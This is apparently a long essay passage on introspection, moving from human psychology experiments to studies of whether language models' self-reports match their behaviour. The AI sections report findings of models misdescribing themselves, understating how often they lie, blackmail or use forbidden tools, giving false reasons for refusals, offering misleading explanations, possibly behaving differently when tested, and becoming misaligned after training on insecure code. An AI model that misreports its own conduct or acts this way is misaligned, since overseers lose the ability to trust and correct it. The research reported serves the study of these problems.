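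Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment but later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight switches. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for a picture they knew they hadn't chosen. Grassi and colleagues also found that people's pupils widened when a switched picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned the switch.

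The figure of 92 per cent is probably too high, because a person who is told about the trick and sees both pictures again may remember her choice even if she didn't notice the switch at the time. People also find it easier to doubt a computer that shows the wrong picture than a man who hands them a photograph. But other studies also suggest that the original figures were too low. In *This is the person you selected* (2014), people who judged faces missed only 27 per cent of the switches at the time. According to *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people are more likely to mention a switch if the experimenter seems incompetent.

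This casts more doubt on people's self-reports than on their self-knowledge. The people who went along with the switch knew what they had chosen, but they gave a stranger reasons for choosing something else because that seemed to be what he wanted.

### Inferring what we think

Social psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that when a person's internal cues are weak, she infers her attitudes from what she does and the circumstances in which she does it, as an observer would. If asked whether she likes brown bread, she may think that she must, since she is always eating it.

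In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice tended to move towards the opinion in the essay, as they would if they inferred their views from what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had been the same. Goethals and Reckman got a more extreme result with high-school students who supported busing children to racially mixed schools. A fellow student secretly working with the researchers argued most of them out of this view. Those students then recalled having opposed busing all along, although the researchers had warned them that their answers would be checked.

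These results apply to the friend who wonders why Nora's behaviour didn't match what she had said. If Nora has since changed her mind, she may sincerely deny that she ever thought otherwise, so it would help if he had written down what she said.

Bem's theory plainly doesn't cover toothache or McGinn's impatience, but it doesn't need to cover every case. An experiment by Valins and Ray is a bigger problem for it. They showed pictures of snakes to people who were afraid of snakes, while playing a heartbeat that stayed calm and that they said was the person's own. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, supposedly because they had inferred that snakes didn't frighten them. But when asked how frightened they were of snakes, both groups gave much the same answers. If the first group did draw that inference, it affected how they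 acted but not what they said. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the similar studies they reviewed.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Bem, arguing in *How we know our own minds* (2009) that we know our own beliefs and decisions by using the same ability we use to interpret other people. This contradicts the common assumption, noted by Peters (2013) in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, that we have to interpret others but not ourselves. The one difference Carruthers allows is that we have extra material to interpret in our own case, such as inner speech and mental pictures (National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, 2011).

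So when the words "I'll object" go through Nora's head, she still has to interpret them as a decision, though she does this too fast to notice. Moran would reply that she knows what she will do because she has made up her mind, without having to interpret anything. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle this. But Carruthers's theory can be tested in one way, since it predicts that people who are bad at reading others will also be bad at reading themselves.

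Like Ryle's lazy pupil, Nora has evidence about herself that others lack, so she may still judge herself better than her friend does. But on Carruthers's view, her friend could judge her just as well if she shared that evidence with him, so she has no privileged access in the strict sense.

Having that evidence can also mislead her. The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the phrase "introspection illusion" for people's habit of judging themselves by what they find when they look inward, but others by what they do. Nora feels indignant about bullies, so she thinks of herself as someone who stands up to them. When a coworker says nothing to a bully, Nora decides the coworker isn't that kind of person, and learning that the coworker was indignant too would do little to change Nora's mind. In one experiment, people who read detailed reports of others' introspections still thought those reports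 were unreliable, though they trusted their own introspections.

Nora can reasonably give weight to her own feelings, which she knows at first hand, but she is wrong to treat them as a substitute for her record. People who predict their peers' generosity better than their own may be making the same mistake.

### Wrong about why, right about what

There is good evidence that people miss the causes of their behavior when those causes are small or seem irrelevant, such as an item's place in a row or a word learned ten minutes earlier. But a person can be wrong about why she does something and still know that she does it. Nisbett and Wilson mention insomniacs who blame stress and overlook an overheated bedroom. Someone who makes this mistake may still predict correctly that he will lie awake tonight.

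Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people predict their own behavior as poorly as they explain it, but their studies mostly didn't test this. In one, 75 students predicted how strong an electric shock they would accept. Some had read that the shocks would do no permanent damage. Most of these students said this had affected their predictions, although it had made no difference. The study shows that they didn't know what had influenced their predictions, but not whether the predictions were right, because nobody gave them any shocks.

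A false explanation does harm when circumstances change. If Nora believes that she keeps quiet because she is tired, she will expect to speak up on Thursday as long as she gets an early night. Latané and Darley found a real case of this in their experiments, which showed that the more people witness an emergency, the less likely each is to help. Witnesses denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard about the experiments predicted that they would behave the same way alone or with others. Unless they were unlike everyone else, they must have been wrong about how they would behave in at least one of those situations.

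People also make wrong predictions when they rely on a theory of what they ought to like. Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked people what they looked for in a partner, and men typically stressed looks while women stressed earning potential. These stated preferences didn't predict whom they chose at a speed-dating event or over the following month.

Timothy Wilson later found that thinking about reasons can make self-reports less accurate. He and his colleagues asked people to rate how interesting they found some puzzles. The ratings of those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked the puzzles were less closely related to how long they played with each one. When couples listed the reasons for their feelings before rating their relationship, their ratings predicted less accurately whether they were still together six months later, although making the list may itself have changed some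 of the relationships. In other studies, people who focused on how they felt, without asking why, gave ratings that matched their behaviour more closely. If that holds for Nora, the trainee should ask her what she expects to do before asking her to explain it.

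## Do language models behave as they say they do?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it to act as a helpful assistant. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and one answer shows little about its dispositions. To measure a disposition, researchers give a model many different requests, repeat each one many times, and count how often it responds in a certain way. Each time, they start a new conversation, in which the model has no record of the earlier ones. Researchers can do this easily with a model, but a psychologist couldn't put Nora through Thursday's meeting ten times without her remembering the previous one.

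Asking a model what it is like takes even less work. If its answers were accurate, developers could use a questionnaire to find out whether it is reckless or prone to flattery.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Most early studies gave models personality questionnaires written for people. When the answers didn't match the models' behaviour, it was unclear whether the models were wrong about themselves or whether traits such as extraversion don't describe how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses this question with 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements for models to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described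 a request and offered four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times.

The rated statements fell into five groups, and a model's answers within each group tended to correlate. Contreras then sent each model 20 requests that an ordinary user might make, such as one for restaurant recommendations. Each request was sent five times, producing 2,500 responses in total. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them for all five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500.

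| Trait | Correlation between self-reports and human ratings | Correlation between human ratings and model judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholding its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Caution (refusing doubtful requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (originality and strong opinions) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Wordiness | 0.40 | 0.53 |
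| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The people and the model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched the people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less cautious than the average model, while people rated it slightly more cautious than average.

Wordiness was a partial exception. Models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote longer answers than the rest (r = 0.12), but they tended to offer more unrequested help (r = 0.35).

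Vazire's work on people suggests that self-reports should be accurate for traits that are easy to see and not very flattering, such as wordiness. Caution is also easy to see, since the human ratings were most reliable on that trait. Contreras suggests that developers may train models to present themselves as careful, regardless of how careful they are.

### Why consistent answers can be wrong

The models' answers were very consistent. When Contreras split the 30 rounds into two halves, the models' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more. Answers to different statements about the same trait also agreed closely, with a coefficient of at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

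This makes the questionnaire reliable, but it would be valid only if the lasting differences it detects were differences in the trait it is meant to measure. Katsafanas's angry customer would probably call himself patient every day for a month, however the researcher worded the question. His answers would be reliable because his opinion of himself is stable, but they would stay the same even if his temper got worse.

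A model may likewise have a stable habit of describing itself in a certain way. That habit is also a disposition, but not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure.

An unreliable test of behaviour could also have produced these low correlations, as it did for the four imaginary volunteers in the stop-signal task. But the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78 for caution, and the observed correlation was −0.14. After Contreras corrected for unreliability, the correlation for wordiness rose to 0.71, and those for the other four traits stayed between −0.18 and 0.26.

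Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's, so using only model judges would have made the self-reports look more accurate. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Contreras made several such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, language models apply a shared standard of responsiveness that differs from people's, and a developer who used one model to check another's self-report would be misled.

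### Asking about the behaviour itself

An agent's general statement about itself can be true and still poorly predict how it responds to particular requests. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked the two more closely by building the requests from the statements. They took statements from human questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as claims about the advice a model gives. They turned each of 155 such claims into scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one that fits the claim and one that goes against it. People checked the scenarios and kept 2,262.

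In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't looked at his savings or his work schedule. Grok 4 told him to book it. All ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario from each of 25 models. To compare advice with self-reports, they used only scenarios that divided people, because a model that generally favours seeing the other person's side might rightly advise against doing so when the other person is plainly in the wrong. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

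That contrast is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it seems. The midpoint of a questionnaire scale doesn't correspond to half of a set of scenarios, and a generally careful adviser might well recommend the impulsive option in 55 per cent of cases chosen because sensible people disagree about them. Stronger evidence is that the models' self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice. A lack of settled tendencies can't explain this failure, because even on the scenarios that split people evenly, a model usually gave the same advice in more than 90 per cent of its samples.

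*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used a looser test, giving 12 models questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-control, then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion attached, to see whether it would give in. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, which is more than chance should produce. But only 52 per cent of those significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance alone would give 50 per cent.

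This shows that models' questionnaire scores don't mean what the same scores would mean for a person, but it doesn't quite show that the models were wrong about themselves. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, whereas a model could truthfully call itself kind and still stick to its opinion about a moral dilemma.

Han and colleagues also told models to play an agreeable character. The models' descriptions of themselves changed a great deal, but how often they gave in to the user hardly changed. A model's self-reports seem much easier to alter than its behavior.

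The same group later tried narrower questions, since broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a game. They ran each model under dozens of settings to see whether its behaviour varied with its answers. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 across three tasks, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. Among individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

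When the questions and the task share a conversation, the model's answers become part of the input for the task. Its statement may therefore help to produce the behaviour, much as being asked for a prediction changed what Sherman's telephone subjects agreed to. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, models' statements were no longer linked to how readily they gave in to users. The statements were still linked to implicit bias, measured by how a model pairs names with good and bad words. But in the shared conversations, the more firmly a model stated that it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were, so its statement would mislead a user who trusted it. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern.

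### Do models overrate themselves?

A fair test should check whether models overrate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 models a 15-item questionnaire about altruism and 17 choices, such as whether a friend with a free Saturday should relax or help a neighbour move. On a percentage scale, the models rated their own altruism at 77.5 on average, but they chose the altruistic option only 65.6 per cent of the time. Eighteen of the 24 overrated themselves by more than five points. Grok 4 Fast overrated itself the most, rating itself 89 but choosing the altruistic option 56 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly underrated itself.

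The percentages make the two measures look more alike than they are. A self-rating of 77.5 per cent is an average of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. A model that mildly agrees that it is helpful hasn't predicted that it will choose the altruistic option 77.5 per cent of the time. The models were also advising a friend, so the friend would be the one giving up a Saturday.

The direction of the error varies across studies. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, where the models often rated themselves as *more* impulsive than they were in concrete scenarios. The models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested seemed to err in the opposite direction.

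The question has a clearer answer when a model predicts its own success, because the prediction can be compared directly with the result. Researchers at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could judge quite well how likely their answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right, but models trained to predict whether they would know an answer did less well on new kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before making its prediction.

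Every model was overconfident. Most could nevertheless tell, better than chance, which tasks they would solve. This resembles the students who handed in their theses three weeks late but roughly in the order they had predicted. (A model could manage it by recognising tasks that are hard for any model, so it needn't involve privileged access.)

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for a solved task and charging a dollar for a failed one. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to turn down about half and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing.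 Both chose sensibly given their stated odds of success, but GPT-4.1's stated odds remained too high.

Models' estimates didn't reliably improve as they got further into a task. Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step of long programming tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they progressed.

### Where stated preferences do carry over

The best evidence that models' self-reports match their behavior comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their preference between every two of 72 donation recipients. In separate conversations, a user asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

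These figures are much higher than any in Contreras's table, but the two questions are very similar. Most people would also give similar answers to "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" The refusals are more impressive because nobody had asked the models about refusing. Models often declined to give any advice on donations, and they declined more often when they had ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

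The models' preferences had much less effect on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers in a reading quiz would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they liked and one did worse, all by less than one percentage point, while two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks, where models used tools to search the web or solve security puzzles, the researchers found no effect, though they tested only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

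Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven models wrote essays, grant proposals and other pieces for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the piece written for an outcome the model preferred 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance. The models were capable of better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary, finding that models' persistence at a task did depend on who would receive a donation.

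The models had said only what they preferred, not that they would work harder for it, so the weak effects on quality don't show that their self-reports were false. A surgeon may like some patients more than others and operate equally well on all of them. If Slama and colleagues had asked the models how much their preferences would affect their quiz scores, "very little" would have been a good answer.

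The reasons the models gave for refusing are more doubtful. In the quiz, some models refused because, they said, answering would be cheating, but their pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did something similar when they chose items by position but gave quality as their reason.

### Do the questions create the gap?

Much of the mismatch between the values models state and how they behave may come from the way researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflicted. Researchers usually make the model pick one value from each pair. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed "equal" and "depends", and ranked the values using only the answers that picked one, the ranking matched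 behaviour much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation between this stated ranking and the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

So forcing models to choose makes them state preferences they don't really have, which lowers the share of stated preferences that are real. That is a good reason to let a model answer "depends", which is the right answer for many dispositions. It is the right answer for Nora, for example, if someone asks whether she stands up to bullies.

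But when models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time. Their few firm choices hardly matched their stated values, and for some models the correlation was negative. Andric had the same problem in a pilot study that offered a balanced option between selfish and altruistic: every model chose it every time. The behaviour measured in these studies therefore depends on the format almost as much as the self-reports do.

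Contreras's results also cast doubt on the hope of fixing self-reports with a better questionnaire. The rated statements and the described requests were both self-reports about the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders (the average correlation was −0.07). If two ways of asking a model about its caution disagree that much, at least one is a poor guide, and we can find out which only by observing what the model does.

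### Few models, artificial tests

Contreras's correlations also come from just 25 models, several of them from the same developers. For wordiness, the plausible range for the correlation is −0.18 to 0.70, so the relationship could be strong or absent. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Asking each model more questions wouldn't help, because that would only measure the same 25 models more precisely.

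The average over all five traits is less uncertain and lies between −0.07 and 0.18. That is below the 0.26 that Vazire and Mehl found for students' everyday behaviour, so these models probably described themselves less accurately than people do, though the tests were very different. In Andric's study, self-ratings of altruism and choices correlated at 0.36, but the range, from −0.04 to 0.66, is too wide to show whether the self-ratings were uninformative or more accurate than most people's.

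Comparing models with one another is also only one way to test their self-knowledge. A model can't easily know whether it is more cautious than other models, and its "4" may be equivalent to another model's "3". It might still know which requests make it more cautious, just as Nora knew that she was boldest at home. Barkan and colleagues tested each model against its own results on over a thousand tasks, which may partly explain why their models did better than Contreras's.

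None of these tests closely resembles real use. Contreras used 20 requests, only four for each trait. Taubenfeld and colleagues told models to commit to one course of action, and Andric's models had to reply with a single letter. In real use, models work under a company's own instructions, sometimes for hours, and with users who argue back. Even a change in the style of language can shift behaviour. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, a model's profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93, but its profiles from different styles of language correlated at 0.76 on average, and in one case at only 0.37. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

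The conversations used to measure behaviour are artificial, which is a reason to doubt that the results carry over to real use, but the self-reports come from even more artificial conversations. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions would learn more about its caution by sending it a few hundred real questions from past patients than by asking it how cautious it is. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.04 between direct self-reports and behaviour. It also found that models understate how often they behave harmfully, which is the error that would matter most to the hospital.

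## Do language models know anything about themselves that an outsider does not?

Suppose a language model correctly reports that it makes more mistakes in algebra than in geography. If nearly every model does, someone who had never used this one could have predicted the same. The model's report might therefore come from general knowledge about language models rather than knowledge of itself.

A self-report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than predictions made without consulting the agent. Nisbett and Wilson compared people with onlookers for this reason. Researchers can run stricter comparisons with language models, because they can give an outsider exactly the same information as the subject, swap the two roles, and change the subject's behaviour between questions.

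### Predicting the second letter

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Looking Inward*. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might continue with "Fuji". The researchers asked the model what the second letter of its continuation would be, then gave it the phrase in a separate conversation to check its answer, which should be "u" if it continued with "Fuji". They asked for a letter because a model asked for the whole word could simply continue the phrase. They also asked whether the next number it gave would be even, and whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

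At first, the models predicted their own behaviour little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. So Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
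|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. General ability can't explain this result, because GPT-4o was the more capable model. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. If it had only memorised facts about itself in the earlier training, it should have kept describing its old behaviour.

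Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally computes the answer it would give and then identifies the requested letter in it. That would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

One question, closer to a disposition, was whether the model would abandon its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, reached 76.5 per cent. So the model's advantage disappeared on the question for which a self-report would have been most useful, since a developer can find out the second letter of a response just by running the model.

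### Better than which outsider?

Llama and GPT-4o are quite different models, which may be why each was poor at predicting the other. If a model very similar to Llama could predict Llama's answers as well as Llama does, then Llama's advantage over GPT-4o may come from its resemblance to itself rather than from knowledge that outsiders lack.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 models, some of which were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training had started from. For pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of an unrelated model, but they matched a near-twin's about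 as well. Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

The study shows that a model gives only weak evidence of introspection when it predicts itself better than a very different model can. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because its models weren't trained to predict themselves, and the outsiders in Binder's study had learned from thousands of answers by the model they were predicting.

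Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan set a lower standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). On their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state correctly and that state helped to cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then says whether its temperature is high or low. (Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.)

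Song and colleagues responded to this definition with their story of the sleeping man and the thermometer, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked four models for factual or crazy sentences about subjects such as elephants and unicorns. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Their guesses were no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

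Temperature is an unfair test in one way, because the software applies it after the network has calculated how likely each word is. The model has no record of the setting and can only guess it from the sentence, as an outsider would. The model's failure is a good argument for a stricter definition, but weak evidence about whether models know the tendencies they acquired in training.

The stricter definition compares the model with an outsider who uses no more computation, which raises a question about the second letter. If the outsider may run the model, he can give Llama the phrase and read off the letter with about the same computation, and he will hardly ever be wrong. Song and colleagues still cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, so they presumably have in mind an outsider who can't run the model. Finding out how a model behaves across thousands of situations by running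 it takes much more computation, and a reliable self-report would save a great deal of it.

### Asking about tendencies

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested such self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves*, the study that found an average correlation of 0.04 between models' self-reports and their behaviour. They used nine evaluations, each of which counts how often a model does something:

- treating applicants differently by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans and parole
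- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- answering exam questions correctly
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- passing such customers on to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting someone die in an invented scenario.

There were twelve models, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with and without reasoning before they answered.

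Each evaluation covered a range of conditions. In the fourth, the conditions were exam subjects, and the model's rate for each subject was the share of its correct answers that it gave up. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict its rate for each subject and correlated the predictions with the real rates. They left out cases where the behaviour was too constant or too noisy for anyone to predict, then averaged the correlations across models and evaluations.

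| What the predictor saw | Whom the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
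| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, shown to the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.24 does not by itself show even modest self-knowledge, because a model can tell from reading an exam question that it is tricky and that any assistant might waver on it. So Blandfort and Pawar showed the same model the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do. The correlation was 0.28, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The models' predictions were therefore no less accurate when the question was about AI agents in general.

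A model asked about AI agents in general might be imagining itself, especially since the descriptions addressed it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions without that word. In this check, which used a separate set of conditions, the scores were 0.37 for questions about the model itself and 0.38 for questions about AI agents in general.

The 0.35 in the table came from asking the other models about *themselves* and averaging their answers. This average predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own answers did, but it had a slight advantage because averaging cancels some individual errors. A fairer check compares each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If the models' answers drew on information unavailable to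 outsiders, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave models' records to Claude Sonnet 4, which made better predictions from them than the models themselves did. But Sonnet 4 may just be good at reading records, so they had six models each read the records of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

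How much a negative result means depends on how much there was to know. Models largely agree about which exam subjects are hard, and only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in accuracy was particular to one model. Self-knowledge could hardly have helped there. With the airline's rules, the share was about 97 per cent, yet the models' self-predictions reached only 0.11 even when they saw the items. (They saw only the opening of each conversation, and it would be hard for anyone to foresee the rest.)

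The study found one small sign of self-knowledge. When the models saw the exact items, their answers about themselves helped slightly to predict their behaviour, even after accounting for how the other models behaved (partial correlation 0.12). Most of this effect came from two evaluations, one on bias and one on giving up correct answers. It could also mean that a model noticed something in the items that the other models missed, which wouldn't require self-knowledge.

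### "I would not"

Models answered more favourably when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave themselves rates 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model said that agents would lie in 40 per cent of cases, for example, we would expect it to say about 25 per cent for itself. The difference was smaller, 0.09, when models saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves higher than other agents.

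When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of exactly zero, whereas it seems to estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. In one comparison, 72 per cent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, against 49 per cent of the answers about agents in general. This fits well with Anscombe's distinction between an intention and a prediction, although the researchers had asked for a prediction both times.

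Describing the behaviour more fully could make the denials worse. One Gemini model estimated that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time. When the description said explicitly that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, the model's estimate fell to zero.

The three strongest models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. The uncertainty is large enough that they could be modestly better, but where they did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

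### Teaching a model about itself

If models can't predict their own tendencies, perhaps developers could train them to. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models agreed with various kinds of questions, then trained each model on its own results. All four became much better at predicting how often they would agree, including on kinds of questions left out of the training.

But the training also changed how the models behaved. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both a model's behaviour and its descriptions of itself, so teaching a model to say "I agree with questions like this 60 per cent of the time" could also change how often it agreed. Llama's behaviour changed about five times as much as that of Gemma, a Google model, and afterwards Llama was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. The developers need a description that will still be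 true after the model has learned it, and they may have to measure and train again to find one.

The training also made some models behave more like the others, which made them easier for anyone to predict. On the bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But predictions based only on the other models' behaviour improved too, by 0.13, which leaves about 0.09 that could be new self-knowledge. There was no consistent gain on exam accuracy or on giving up correct answers.

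### Explanations that help an outsider

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which studies how models explain their decisions. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation accurately describes how the first model decides, it should improve the second model's predictions.

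The explanation helped for all 18 models the researchers tested, on 7,000 pairs of cases. They measured the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removed. If the second model were right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the explanation would have removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 20 per cent. The actual figures ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

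A sensible explanation might help even if another model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 (GPT-5). Mayne and colleagues argue that this shows the models have privileged self-knowledge.

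The advantage looks real but small. GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9 per cent of the errors, and substitute explanations from an outsider removed 31.7 per cent, almost nine-tenths as many. The outsider also had little information, because it had given the same answer about one patient but hadn't seen how the first model judged anyone else. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which the outsider had more information. Two small models were each trained to predict how their own answers would change if the prompt were different. Each learned to do so, but the other model learned just as much about those answers from the same examples. Larger models might have kept an advantage, since Binder and colleagues also found almost none in the weakest model they tested.

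Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study misled every model relying on them into making the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Across all the models, explanations removed 43 per cent of the prediction errors about diabetes but only 6 per cent of those about moral dilemmas.

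### Models that call themselves harmful

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used this effect to test whether models notice when they have changed. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the misalignment.

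At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. For each prompt, another model scored the worst of ten replies. The researchers also asked each model whether it was good or evil, harmless or harmful, and so on. Sometimes they asked indirectly, by telling a model to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil.

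On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves at 0.62. Across all 15 versions, the rankings by self-rating and by harmfulness correlated at 0.79. These self-reports matched behavior far better than those in *Strangers to Themselves*. A developer who had damaged a model by accident could learn of it by asking the model.

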